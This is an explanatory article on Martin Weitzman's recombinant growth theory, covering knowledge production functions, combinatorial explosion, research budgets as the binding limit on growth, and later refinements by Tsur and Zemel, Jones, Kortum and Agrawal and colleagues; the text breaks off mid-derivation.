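# Martin Weitzman's "Recombinant Growth" (1998): how ideas combine and what limits growth

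## The growth problem and the idea of recombination

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, presents a theory of economic growth in which people make new ideas by combining old ones. An "idea" here is anything that lets people get more out of the same materials, such as a technique, a design or a recipe. Each successful combination can itself be combined with other ideas, so the number of untried combinations rises very quickly as knowledge accumulates. Weitzman concluded that economies will not run short of possible ideas, and that growth depends in the end on how many of them people can develop into usable form.

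Weitzman, a New Yorker born in 1942, studied mathematics and physics before taking a doctorate in economics at MIT. He taught at Yale, at MIT and, from 1989, at Harvard. His later research centred on the environment, including climate change, biodiversity and the economics of catastrophes, according to Harvard University's memorial page, *Martin Weitzman*. He died in 2019. Growth theory was something of a sideline for him. He circulated *Recombinant Growth* (1995) as a Harvard working paper, and Weitzman's *Vita* (2014) lists a short article, "Hybridizing Growth Theory", from May 1996, two years before the full version came out.

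### The knowledge production function

Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, pointed out that an hour of work in the United States produced about ten times as much value around 1990 as it had a century earlier. Better technology surely accounted for much of the gain, but the standard growth model of the 1950s, Robert Solow's, left the source of that technology unexplained. Romer made it the product of research that firms pay for. His most basic premise was that a design, once worked out, can serve any number of users at no further design cost. The economist Charles Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the example of a computer chip. To double its output, a company needs a second factory and workforce, but it does not have to invent the chip again. Because knowledge is not used up when more people use it, a growing stock of knowledge can keep raising output per person.

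A model of this kind needs an equation for how much new knowledge comes out of a given research effort. Economists call it the knowledge production function, and a common form is

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, roughly the number of useful ideas so far, and Ȧ is the amount that researchers add to it per year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers increases discoveries. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries; below 1, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ determines how existing knowledge affects new research. Jones explains that φ is positive if past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which he calls standing on shoulders. It is negative if the easy discoveries are made first and later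 ones get harder, as when each catch from a pond stocked with only 100 fish makes the next one harder.

A good deal hangs on φ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

Ȧ/A = δ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed. If φ is exactly 1, A drops out of the right-hand side and knowledge grows at the same percentage rate for ever. If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates and the growth rate falls towards zero. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so fast that A becomes infinite at a definite date. This is called a finite-time explosion, or often a singularity.

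Romer set φ at 1 and acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of his model. The choice made the algebra easy, and he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He thought that whether they would eventually shrink was an empirical question that a theory like his could not settle.

In Romer's version, however, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, since research effort had risen for decades without a matching rise in growth. He proposed a φ below 1, which means that growth can stay constant only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to offset the rising denominator. If L grows at a rate n, the numerator grows at λn and the denominator at (1−φ)g, where g is the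 growth rate of knowledge. Setting the two equal gives g = λn/(1−φ). With λ at 1, φ at one half and a research workforce growing by 1% a year, knowledge grows by 2% a year. Long-run growth in Jones's model therefore depends on population growth, which economists usually take as given.

Both men assumed φ rather than deriving it. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, make the same point about the growth literature of the period in general. Economists wanted balanced growth, a path on which output, capital and knowledge all grow at the same constant percentage rate, and they got it by imposing restrictions on how knowledge is produced. This is uncomfortable because a φ of 0.9 and a φ of 1.1 imply such different futures. An exponent also doesn't explain how researchers use old knowledge to produce new knowledge. Weitzman set out to give the knowledge production function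 microfoundations, which means deriving it from an account of how people arrive at individual ideas.

### Ideas bred like plants

Weitzman modeled invention on the agricultural research station, where breeders cross existing plant varieties and then grow the hybrids to test them. Most are no improvement, but the few worth keeping join the breeding stock and can be crossed with one another and with all the older varieties. He treated ideas in the same way. A combination is a set of existing ideas that somebody has put together but not yet tested, which he called a "hybrid" or "seed idea". If its development succeeds, it adds one to A, the number of useful ideas.

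Weitzman's historical example was Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, which the New Things Under the Sun explainer *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells. Edison tried thousands of materials in combination with the rest of his lamp. For a while he was sure that platinum was the answer, and he told a scientific meeting so. Then a carbon filament glowed for more than 13 hours, according to Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer*. Each trial was a combination in Weitzman's sense, and nearly all of them failed. The one that worked became an ingredient in desk lamps, spotlights and headlights. The example also shows that the word "idea" has to be broad enough to cover both a strip of carbon and a whole lamp.

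The idea of recombination was already old. Joseph Schumpeter had described economic development as the carrying out of "new combinations" of existing things and forces. *Recombinant Growth* lists his *Theory of Economic Development* in its bibliography, along with "Mathematical Creation", a 1908 essay by the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré recalled a sleepless night, after black coffee, when ideas rose in crowds and collided until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had established the existence of a new class of functions and had only to write out the results. He added that an inventor could not examine all the possible combinations in a lifetime but does not have to, because the fruitless ones hardly ever reach the conscious mind. In Edison's workshop, by contrast, failed combinations took up as much bench time as any others.

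In 1993, Romer observed that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set allow more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, takes this remark as the starting point for Weitzman's model. With 266 ingredients, each either in the mixture or out of it, there are about 10^80 possible mixtures, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. In many processes, order also matters. Twenty steps in making a chip can be arranged in more than 10^18 sequences, and someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have got through less than a fifth of them.

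According to a story that Jones repeats, the economist George Akerlof heard one of these calculations at an early seminar and asked whether most of the combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. The objection is a good one, because a huge number of combinations does nothing for growth if hardly any are worth having, and the total doesn't show how many are. How serious the objection is depends on what happens when successful combinations are added to the stock of ideas, and working that out requires counting.

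### Counting the pairs

Pairs are enough to show the mechanism, although Weitzman's model also covers larger sets. With A ideas in stock, each can go with A−1 others. That counts every pair twice, so the number of different pairs is A(A−1)/2. The explainer starts with 100 ideas, hence 4,950 pairs, and supposes that 1% of pairs turn out to be useful. Researchers test every pair once. The successes join the stock, and in the next round researchers test all the pairs that the newcomers have made possible. Rounding down each time (the explainer rounds up once, which makes no real difference), the stock develops like this:

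| Round | Ideas at start | New pairs to test | New useful ideas | Ideas at end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 149 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 209 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 316 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 596 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 1,871 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 17,591 | 840% |

The growth rate dips in the second round because the first had a backlog of untested pairs to draw on. The first three rounds look like ordinary exponential growth at 40% or 50% a round, but by the sixth, the new ideas outnumber all the earlier ones by more than eight to one.

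The growth rate keeps rising because each new idea can pair with every idea already in stock. If 1% of pairings yield a new idea, an idea that arrives when the stock is near 180 leads to about 1.8 further ideas in the following round, and one that arrives when the stock is around 1,200 leads to about 12. This number rises with the stock and never levels off. When the number of possible combinations outgrows any constant percentage rate like this, it is called a combinatorial explosion.

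A low success rate can stop the explosion Akerlof questioned, not just delay it. If only 0.5% of pairs are useful, the same 100 ideas grow to 124, then 137, then 145, and growth stops at 156, because each new idea leads on average to less than one more. The explosion needs a starting stock of roughly 1/(2p) ideas, where p is the success rate. That is about 50 ideas when one pair in a hundred works, and about 5,000 when one in ten thousand does. A modern economy probably has enough. The United States patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses, and if each counted as a single idea, any success rate above about one in 300,000 would be sufficient. But these calculations assume that the success rate is fixed. Counting pairs cannot rule out that combinations of already complicated things get harder and harder to make work, in which case p falls as A rises, and too many combinations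 may be as useless as chicken ice cream for the explosion to happen.

If every existing pair of ideas has the same chance each year of yielding something useful, then Ȧ is proportional to A(A−1)/2. This makes φ close to 2, and any φ above 1 makes A infinite in finite time. Tsur and Zemel call this growth "unrealistic". The numbers in the table stay finite only because each round takes a fixed amount of time.

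Several later researchers have nonetheless studied combination without any research costs, mostly to study prehistory. In the model of Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman, people combine items at random in pairs, triples and larger sets, and larger sets are less likely to work. Technology grows slowly for a very long time and then takes off. They argue that an industrial revolution was therefore bound to happen somewhere at some time, perhaps regardless of institutions. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, turned the same equation into a random process in which old items can also disappear, as harness shops did after the car. They proved that such a process must either die out or explode in finite time, so it cannot keep growing at a constant rate.

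One of their examples begins with 10 items and no losses. A single item gives rise to a new one at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, a pair at 0.01 squared, a triple at 0.01 cubed and so on. The stock becomes infinite after about 242 units of time on average, give or take 12. It takes about 195 of those units to grow from 10 items to 100, and the remaining 47 to grow from 100 to infinity.

Steel and his colleagues see the same "hockey stick" in the history of tools. Early hominins had perhaps a dozen kinds, people in the last Ice Age had several hundred, Mesopotamia had thousands, and there are billions today. Weitzman also remarked in passing that a long slow stretch followed by an explosion fits the history of innovation. The resemblance is weak evidence for combination in particular, since any process in which growth feeds on itself strongly enough will produce a similar curve.

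Growth over the past century no longer fits the counting argument. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* recounts that real output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 2% or so a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the financial crisis of 2008. At that pace it doubles every 35 years. The stock of techniques that inventors could combine grew enormously over the same period, which by the counting argument should have made growth speed up decade after decade. Weitzman looked to the cost of testing combinations to explain why it didn't.

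## Why processing capacity sets the growth rate

### When the testing budget runs out

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the explainer that gives the 100-idea example, assumes that it costs $1 million to combine two ideas and find out whether they work. The United States produced $21 trillion of output in 2020, so if Americans had spent all of it on research, they could have tested 21 million pairs that year.

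In round 6 of the table above (the explainer counts from zero and calls it period 5), researchers face 1.57 million new pairs. Testing them all would cost $1.57 trillion, about 7.5% of output, which the country could afford. Round 7 brings 153 million new pairs, which would cost $153 trillion to test, more than seven times output. Even if the country spent its entire output on testing, researchers could test only 14% of them.

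A research budget of 3% of output, or $630 billion, runs out a round earlier. It pays for 630,000 tests, which is enough for all 127,540 pairs in round 5 but only 40% of the pairs in round 6. If 1% of tests succeed, researchers find 6,300 useful ideas in round 6 instead of the 15,720 they would find by testing every pair. From then on, 630,000 tests yield 6,300 useful ideas whether two million or two billion pairs are waiting. The limit is now processing capacity, meaning the resources the economy can spend on testing combinations and developing them into useful ideas.

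This explains why the explosion ends, but not why growth then settles at a steady percentage. If the budget stayed at $630 billion, researchers would add 6,300 ideas a year, which is 10% growth when the stock is 63,000 ideas but only 1% when it is 630,000. For percentage growth to hold steady, the budget has to rise as fast as knowledge. The explainer compares the economy to an animal population with plenty of food, which grows at a constant rate because each animal has the same number of young. Similarly, each technology brings in income, part of which pays for a fixed number of new technologies. Whether each technology brings in as much as the last depends on how output responds to knowledge, so the model needs an equation for output as well as one for research.

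### Two inputs, combinations and money

Weitzman's model works in separate periods, like the rounds in the table. Tsur and Zemel restate it in continuous time, which makes the algebra shorter. Let C(A) be the number of possible combinations of A ideas, so that for pairs C(A) = A(A−1)/2. Its derivative, C′(A), is the number of extra combinations that one more idea makes possible. For pairs this is roughly A. The number of new combinations per year, H, is therefore

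H = C′(A) · Ȧ

With 1,000 ideas in stock and 20 new ones a year, H is about 20,000 pairs.

The economy produces output Y and spends a share s of it on testing, so each new combination receives sY/H. The success function, π, is the probability that a combination becomes a useful idea, given the research spending on it. Multiplying the number of combinations by their chance of success gives the year's useful ideas:

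Ȧ = H · π(sY/H)

A combination of ideas has no chance of success if nobody spends money on it. More spending improves the chance, which can never exceed 1, and each further dollar helps no more than the one before. Marchese, Marsiglio and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth and Intellectual Property Rights*, add that researchers cannot get new knowledge out of the same combination twice. They also point out that the equation has constant returns, so doubling both the number of combinations and the money spent doubles the number of useful ideas.

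Doubling only one of the two is another matter. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, uses the success function π(x) = βx/(βx+1), where x is the spending on a combination and β measures how efficiently research turns combinations into useful ideas. Setting β at 1 and holding the research budget at 100 units, the equation gives these results:

| New combinations | Spending on each | Chance of success | Useful ideas |
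|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 90.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99% | 99.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.9 |

In the top row money is plentiful, nearly everything works, and researchers would be glad of more combinations. In the bottom rows, ten times as many combinations produce less than 1% more useful ideas. When spending on a combination is very small, the curve of π is almost a straight line from the origin, with a slope of π′(0). This slope is the chance of success that the first unit of spending buys. Replacing π(x) with π′(0)·x gives

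Ȧ ≈ H · π′(0) · sY/H = π′(0) · sY

and H cancels. If there are a hundred times as many combinations, each gets a hundredth of the money and has a hundredth of the chance. This is the algebra behind Weitzman's claim that growth depends in the end on processing ideas rather than on thinking of them.

The research budget grows with the economy, so the cancellation works only if the number of new combinations grows faster than the budget. Tsur and Zemel explain why it does. Output cannot outgrow knowledge for long, because knowledge drives output. Suppose knowledge and output both double while growing at a constant percentage rate. The research budget also doubles, but the number of new pairs per year quadruples, so spending per pair falls by half. If researchers combine ideas in triples, the number of new combinations per year rises eightfold and spending on each falls to a quarter. At 2% growth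 a year, spending per pair halves every 35 years and approaches zero.

The result also holds when each test has a fixed price, as in the $1 million example. This case is more realistic, since nobody tests 100,000 compounds by spending a few cents on each. Researchers fully fund as many tests as they can afford and leave the other combinations untested. At a success rate of 1%, a useful idea costs $100 million on average, however many combinations are waiting, so the number of useful ideas is again proportional to the budget.

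The limit can also arrive early. With Privileggi's success function and pairs of ideas, the expected cost of a useful idea is

(1/β) · [1 + 2/(2A−3)]

As A grows, this cost falls towards a floor of 1/β, which is 1/π′(0) for his function. It is 12% above the floor when there are 10 ideas in stock, 1% above at 100 and 0.1% above at 1,000. The cost falls this quickly partly because of the switch to continuous time. In Tsur and Zemel's equations, researchers can test new combinations the instant the ideas in them appear. A large enough budget could then buy any amount of knowledge at once, and the long slow stretch before the take-off disappears. In Weitzman's own version, researchers have to wait a period for the latest combinations, so a shortage of combinations can hold growth back at first. Both versions lead to the same long-run growth rate.

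### The growth-rate formula

Output comes from capital and labour, and knowledge makes labour more productive:

Y = F(K, AL)

K is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers, which stays constant. Doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both K and AL doubles Y. The economy invests a share s_K of its output in new capital, and in this version capital never wears out.

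On a balanced growth path, capital and knowledge both grow at the same rate g. Capital therefore increases by gK a year, which must equal the investment in it, s_K·Y. Knowledge increases by gA, which must equal π′(0)·sY. Rearranging,

K = s_K · Y/g and A = s · π′(0) · Y/g

Putting both into the output equation gives

Y = F(s_K · Y/g, s · L · π′(0) · Y/g)

Both terms in the bracket contain Y/g, and constant returns allow it to move outside:

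Y = (Y/g) · F(s_K, s · L · π′(0))

Dividing by Y and multiplying by g leaves the long-run growth rate, which Tsur and Zemel identify as Weitzman's general result:

g = F(s_K, s · L · π′(0))

So growth depends on how much the economy invests in capital, how much it spends on research and how productive that research spending is, but no longer on C(A).

For a worked case, take the Cobb-Douglas production function with a capital exponent of one third, F(K, AL) = K^(1/3) · (AL)^(2/3). Let the economy invest 20% of output in capital and 3% in research, and let L·π′(0) be 0.21. Then

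g = 0.20^(1/3) · (0.03 × 0.21)^(2/3) ≈ 0.020

or about 2.0% a year. The value 0.21 is there to produce a realistic growth rate, so the match with American experience is no evidence for the model. What the case does show is how growth responds when something changes:

| Change | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Success per dollar, π′(0), doubles | 3.2% |
| Research share doubles to 6% | 3.2% |
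| Capital investment share doubles to 40% | 2.5% |
| Researchers combine triples instead of pairs | 2.0% |

The last row is surprising for a theory about combination. Jones later asked what had happened to Romer's and Weitzman's insight that combinatorics should be important. In Weitzman's growth formula, combinatorics serves only to make combinations so plentiful that their number no longer limits growth, and combining ideas in pairs is enough to do that.

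The formula also implies a maximum growth rate, because capital investment and research together cannot exceed total output. With the numbers above, growth is fastest when a third of output goes into capital and two thirds into research, which leaves nothing for consumption. Even then, the economy grows at only about 19% a year.

On the balanced path, output keeps pace with knowledge. Since new knowledge is proportional to output, it is also proportional to existing knowledge, as if φ in the knowledge production function were exactly 1. Weitzman thus derived Romer's assumption from an account of research. But the derivation depends on the output equation as well as on how ideas combine. If effective labour rose only with the square root of A, doubling A would raise output less than doubling the workforce. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the growth rate of output would then eventually fall roughly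 as 2 divided by the number of years elapsed, to 2% after a century and 1% after two, even though new combinations would be as abundant as ever. The growth rate stays constant only if knowledge raises output in just the right proportion, which is an assumption much like Romer's.

The growth rate's dependence on L is also a problem. Under Weitzman's formula, a country with twice as many workers grows at 3.2% instead of 2.0%, and a rising population makes growth accelerate. Jones's objection to Romer, that growth has not risen with research effort, therefore applies here as well. It applies somewhat less strongly, since doubling research spending raises growth by 59% rather than 100%, but the formula still wrongly predicts that growth rises with research effort.

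### How much depends on the first dollar

H drops out of the model because π′(0) is positive and finite. Tsur and Zemel's limit relies on π′(0) being finite, but they do not list this among their conditions on the success function. Privileggi assumes it explicitly, and a simple counterexample shows that the assumption is needed.

Suppose that for small amounts π(x) = √x. This function satisfies the other conditions, since it starts at zero and each further dollar helps less than the last. But its slope at zero is infinite. Cutting the spending on a combination to a hundredth reduces its chance of success only to a tenth, so spreading the same budget over a hundred times as many combinations produces ten times as many useful ideas. The equation for new knowledge becomes

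Ȧ = H · √(sY/H) = √(H · sY)

and H no longer cancels. Substituting H = C′(A)·Ȧ and solving for Ȧ gives

Ȧ = C′(A) · sY

For pairs, C′(A) is roughly A, and the growth rate of knowledge, Ȧ/A, is roughly sY. This rate rises with output, which itself rises with knowledge, so knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. With triples this happens sooner, because C′(A) then rises with the square of A. A limited research budget therefore restrains combinatorial growth only if there is also a limit to how much researchers can achieve by spreading it thinly.

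Testing an idea usually takes some minimum of time and materials. Researchers have to cut, mount and light a filament, for example, before they know whether it will glow, and a millionth of a trial gives them no useful information. A finite slope is a sensible assumption wherever such a minimum exists.

The requirement that π′(0) be positive is mild, as long as proper funding gives a combination some reasonable chance of success. If the slope were zero because the first few dollars spent on a combination bought no chance at all, researchers who divided their money evenly among ever more combinations would eventually achieve nothing. They could avoid this by funding some combinations properly and ignoring the others, as in the $1 million example, and a useful idea would again have a constant average cost.

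### Stagnation, steady growth or explosion

The model makes a stronger assumption that the success function depends on the money spent on a combination but not on A, the number of existing ideas. A dollar therefore buys the same chance of success when there are a million ideas as when there are a hundred. Steady growth over the very long run requires a constant proportion of combinations to be viable, which the explainer describes as a buried assumption. That proportion might fall as ideas grow more complicated, or rise if people invent better ways of finding the good combinations.

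According to the explainer, Weitzman identified conditions that would lead to different growth outcomes, without settling which is true. If ideas become progressively harder to combine and matter enough to progress, growth can halt. If they become easier to combine, the result can be a singularity. Between these extremes are cases of steady exponential growth.

If the cost of a useful idea, 1/π′(0), rises without limit, the second term in the formula goes to zero and the growth rate approaches F(s_K, 0). This limit is zero if knowledge is essential, meaning that capital produces nothing without it, as in the Cobb-Douglas case. There, growth falls from 2.0% to 0.43% if useful ideas become ten times as expensive, and to 0.09% if they become a hundred times as expensive. If capital could instead produce 5% of its own value each year even when knowledge was negligible beside it, an economy that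 invests a fifth of its output would keep growing at 1% or more through capital alone. Such machines are hard to imagine, so stagnation seems the more natural outcome of ever-rising costs.

If a dollar of testing yields half as many successes as before, the same budget produces half as many useful ideas, no matter how large the supply of untested combinations. Poincaré could benefit from a larger supply, since only the promising combinations came to his mind. The researchers in Weitzman's model can't tell which combinations are promising until they spend money testing them, so having more to choose from doesn't improve their choices.

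If the cost of a useful idea falls towards zero instead, the growth rate in the Cobb-Douglas case rises without limit. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* distinguishes growth that keeps accelerating for ever from a finite-time explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date. Weitzman's model can produce both. If the cost falls by 1% a year for reasons outside the economy, the growth rate given by the formula doubles about once a century, and output stays finite at every date. But if the cost falls by a fixed percentage, however small, each time knowledge doubles, new knowledge makes further ideas cheaper and growth explodes in finite time.

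Cheap ideas do not guarantee either outcome, because capital may become the bottleneck. Suppose a machine can produce at most a third of its own value in a year, however much its operators know. If a fifth of output goes into new capital, growth cannot exceed 6.7% a year, even if useful ideas cost nothing. Trammell and Korinek add that basic physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. They think an economy could at most follow such a path until it reached limits, such as land or energy, that had not been important before.

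## How later growth theorists revised the model

Economists know Weitzman's article well (EconPapers lists 288 citations) but have made less use of its model. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, regretted that growth theory had not incorporated the model well, and Jones found it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that combining ideas played only a minor role in the growth rate. Each built a model in which combination matters more. Before them, Tsur and Zemel had kept Weitzman's mechanism but made the economy's research budget a choice within the model.

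### Choosing how much to spend on research

Weitzman fixed the shares of output that go to research and to capital. In Tsur and Zemel's version, people choose these shares to maximize their total satisfaction from consumption over all future time, discounting future satisfaction at a rate ρ that measures their impatience. A government taxes households to pay for research, since the knowledge it produces is free for everyone to use.

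A dollar that people do not consume can go into capital or into knowledge. An economy accumulates both at once only if the two investments earn the same return; otherwise it does better to put everything into one of them. As combinations become plentiful, the cost of a useful idea settles at 1/π′(0), and the common return settles at a constant, r∞. Growth can continue for ever if r∞ is above ρ. If it is below, people eventually prefer to consume what they have. The long-run growth rate is

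g = (r∞ − ρ)/σ

where σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time.

In the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, with L·π′(0) at 0.21, r∞ is 18.7%, the same roughly 19% maximum growth rate that the economy could reach by investing all its output. If ρ is 5% and σ is 2, the optimal growth rate is 6.8% a year, with 24% of income spent on research and 12% on capital. In the original example the shares were 3% and 20%, so by the model's standards that economy does far too little research. Part of the gap is probably due to the model's assumption that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

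Letting people choose the shares makes the most difference when ideas become expensive. With fixed shares, a tenfold rise in the cost of useful ideas cuts growth from 2.0% to 0.43%. When people choose the shares, the same rise cuts r∞ to 4.0%. Growth eventually stops because this is below the 5% rate at which people discount the future.

Even an economy that meets the growth condition can stagnate. Tsur and Zemel show that each starting stock of knowledge has a threshold level of capital, possibly zero, below which an economy eventually stops growing. A very poor economy does no research and builds up capital only until the return falls to ρ. This trap can exist only while combinations are so scarce that useful ideas cost more than they will in the long run. With Privileggi's success function, a useful idea costs only 12% more than its long-run level once there are ten ideas, so the trap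 could then exist only if ρ were at least 93% of r∞. It therefore looks like a minor danger for an economy with any history of invention.

Tsur and Zemel conclude that Weitzman's constant research share is optimal only in the long run. Before then, an economy with little capital for its level of knowledge should do no research until its capital catches up. One with too much capital should put its entire income into research and live off its capital. Once capital and knowledge are in balance, the economy should invest in both, and the research share gradually approaches a constant. The all-or-nothing phases arise because, at any given moment in their model, twice the spending buys twice the knowledge, so there is no reason to spread research out over time. A real country that expanded its research that quickly would waste much of the money.

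None of this brings the number of combinations back into the long-run growth rate. To do that, Jones changed what an idea is worth.

### Keeping only the best

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas and treats them all alike. Matt Clancy finds this odd in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. The light bulb was valuable mainly because it is a better source of light than a candle, not because it gave people a second useful source.

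Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, had already built a model in which the quality of ideas matters. He wanted to explain why American productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw new production techniques at random from a fixed distribution, and producers use only the best one found so far. The better that technique is, the more draws researchers need, on average, to find one that improves on it.

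An earlier working paper, Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), explains what the distribution has to look like. A growing research workforce makes a constant number of improvements each year, so steady growth requires the average improvement to be a constant percentage. This leads to the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β). If β is 2, a quarter of the draws that beat the current best are at least twice as good, however good the current best is. The best of D draws rises in proportion to D^(1/β), so with β still at 2, productivity grows by 2% a year if the number of draws grows by 4%.

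Jones admired Kortum's result but was uneasy that Kortum had to assume a Pareto distribution to get growth. Economists usually derive the Pareto distributions they find elsewhere, such as those in city sizes and incomes, from some process of growth. Kortum's model also has no combinations of ideas.

Jones's answer rests on a theorem about the best of many draws. Let p(x) be the probability that a single draw is better than x. The best of D independent draws is no better than x only if none of them is, which has probability (1 − p(x))^D. If x is the level at which p(x) = m/D, this becomes (1 − m/D)^D, which approaches e^(−m) as D grows, whatever the shape of the distribution the draws come from. If Z is the best draw so far, D·p(Z) therefore approaches a fixed probability distribution with an average of 1, so the chance that the next draw beats the best is, on average, roughly 1/D. Similarly,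 if the climate is stable and each day's temperature is independent, the thousandth day has a one in a thousand chance of being the hottest yet, whatever the local weather is like.

To find out how fast the best draw improves, one solves p(Z) = 1/D. For the simplest thin-tailed distribution, the exponential, p(x) is e^(−x), which gives

Z = ln D

If D grows by a constant percentage each year, Z rises by a constant amount, and its percentage growth fades to zero. But suppose the draws are combinations of N ingredients, each of which is either in or out. Then D = 2^N, and

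Z = N · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 N

so the best combination improves at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients. Raising N from 10 to 20 lifts the number of draws from 1,024 to about a million and roughly doubles the best result. The table gives the level that one draw in D exceeds, for five distributions:

| Distribution | N = 10 (1,024 draws) | N = 20 (1.05 million) | N = 40 (1.1 trillion) | Growth if N grows steadily |
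|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | Fades |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | Steady |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 27.7 | Steady |
| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | 1,150 | Accelerates |
| Pareto, β = 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | Accelerates |

Jones drew on Acemoglu and Azar's *Endogenous Production Networks* (2020), in which each product can use any set of the others as inputs, so one more product doubles every producer's options. Because Acemoglu and Azar add only one product per period, the number of draws grows exponentially and they still need a Pareto distribution.

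Jones also worked out exactly which distributions give steady growth. The answer depends on the percentage by which the chance of beating x falls when x rises by 1%. This percentage is the same at every x for a Pareto distribution, rises in proportion to x for an exponential, and rises roughly with the square of x for a normal. Steady growth requires it to rise as a fixed power of x, and the rate of growth is then the growth rate of N divided by that power. It rises too slowly for a lognormal distribution and too fast for a Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model life expectancy.

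So Jones needs a much less special distribution than Kortum, but the choice of distribution still matters. Clancy defends the normal distribution because averaging many random influences produces it, and a technology with many interacting parts may resemble an average. But if the parts multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them, the same reasoning leads to the lognormal distribution, and growth accelerates without limit.

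In the full model, researchers add ingredients and learn how productive every resulting combination is. The number of ingredients, N, follows an equation of the same form as in Jones's 1995 model, so it grows at a rate of λn/(1−φ). With the values used earlier, this rate is 2% a year, and productivity grows by 2% a year if the draws are exponential and by 1% if they are normal. A larger population no longer means permanently faster growth, which removes one weakness in Weitzman's formula, but growth also fades if the population stops growing.

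Jones points out that thin tails have their own problem. With exponential draws, the expected gap between the best and second-best combinations stays at 1, which is a lead of about 15% over a runner-up at 6.9 but less than 4% over one at 27.7. If a firm's profit depends on its percentage lead over its closest rival, the reward for innovation shrinks as technology improves, and a market economy may stop innovating even though continued growth is possible and desirable. Jones leaves a better account of profits to future work.

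### What it costs to look

The theorem assumes that researchers know how good all 2^N combinations are. Clancy objects that if each one costs something to explore, growth must slow down. Research budgets grow exponentially at best, but the number of combinations researchers must try to find an improvement grows faster. At $1 million a test, the figure from his earlier example, testing the combinations added by the 25th ingredient would cost $16.8 trillion. Testing those added by the 26th would cost $33.6 trillion, well above US output in 2020.

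Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take time, while researchers can reject bad ones, such as chicken ice cream, at a glance. Chess grandmasters face an exploding number of possible lines and still often find the move that a computer ranks best after searching billions. The number of good ideas also stays manageable. Each new ingredient doubles the number of combinations, but by the theorem, the expected number of new combinations that beat the best so far is about 0.7. This is true whether the ingredient is the 11th, which adds 1,024 combinations, or the 41st, which adds 1.1 trillion. In the simplest version of the model, with λ at 1 and φ at 0, each researcher therefore has a constant number of real improvements to work on.

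But the 41st ingredient also brings a billion times as many combinations to reject, so rejecting each one cheaply isn't enough. At a hundredth of a cent each, screening them would cost $110 million, and screening those added by the 61st ingredient would cost $115 trillion. Researchers would have to rule out whole classes of combinations without looking at them. Chess players can do this because similar positions tend to have similar merits. Jones's theorem, however, assumes that every combination is an independent draw, so one that differs from a known failure by a single ingredient is as likely to be the best as any other. Jones expects his result to survive if similarity in value fades quickly as combinations share fewer ingredients, but he doesn't explore that case.

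Clancy suspects that people can still search the possible combinations efficiently, but won't always be able to. Growth might continue if the distribution of productivity across technologies has a thick tail, meaning that extremely productive technologies are fairly common. Efficient search would then make the economy grow faster than exponentially, as it would need to in order to support ever larger searches. He hopes for this outcome but doesn't count on it, because innovation seems to be getting harder.

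### How much one researcher can search

Agrawal and colleagues start from the limits of the individual researcher. Out of a stock of A ideas, each researcher can reach only A^φ, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is one half, a researcher can use 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this growing difficulty the burden of knowledge. The ideas within reach can form

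Z = 2^(A^φ)

combinations (Z here is a number of combinations, not the best draw). Even 100 ideas allow about 10^30. Each researcher's yearly discoveries are

δ · (Z^θ − 1)/θ

where δ is a constant and θ measures how well researchers can search. When Z is large, 1% more combinations lead to about θ% more discoveries. At θ = 1, discoveries rise in step with the number of combinations.

As θ approaches 0, the expression approaches δ · ln Z, which equals δ · ln 2 · A^φ. The logarithm cancels the combinatorial explosion. Multiplying by the effective number of researchers, L^λ, gives

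Ȧ = δ · ln 2 · L^λ · A^φ

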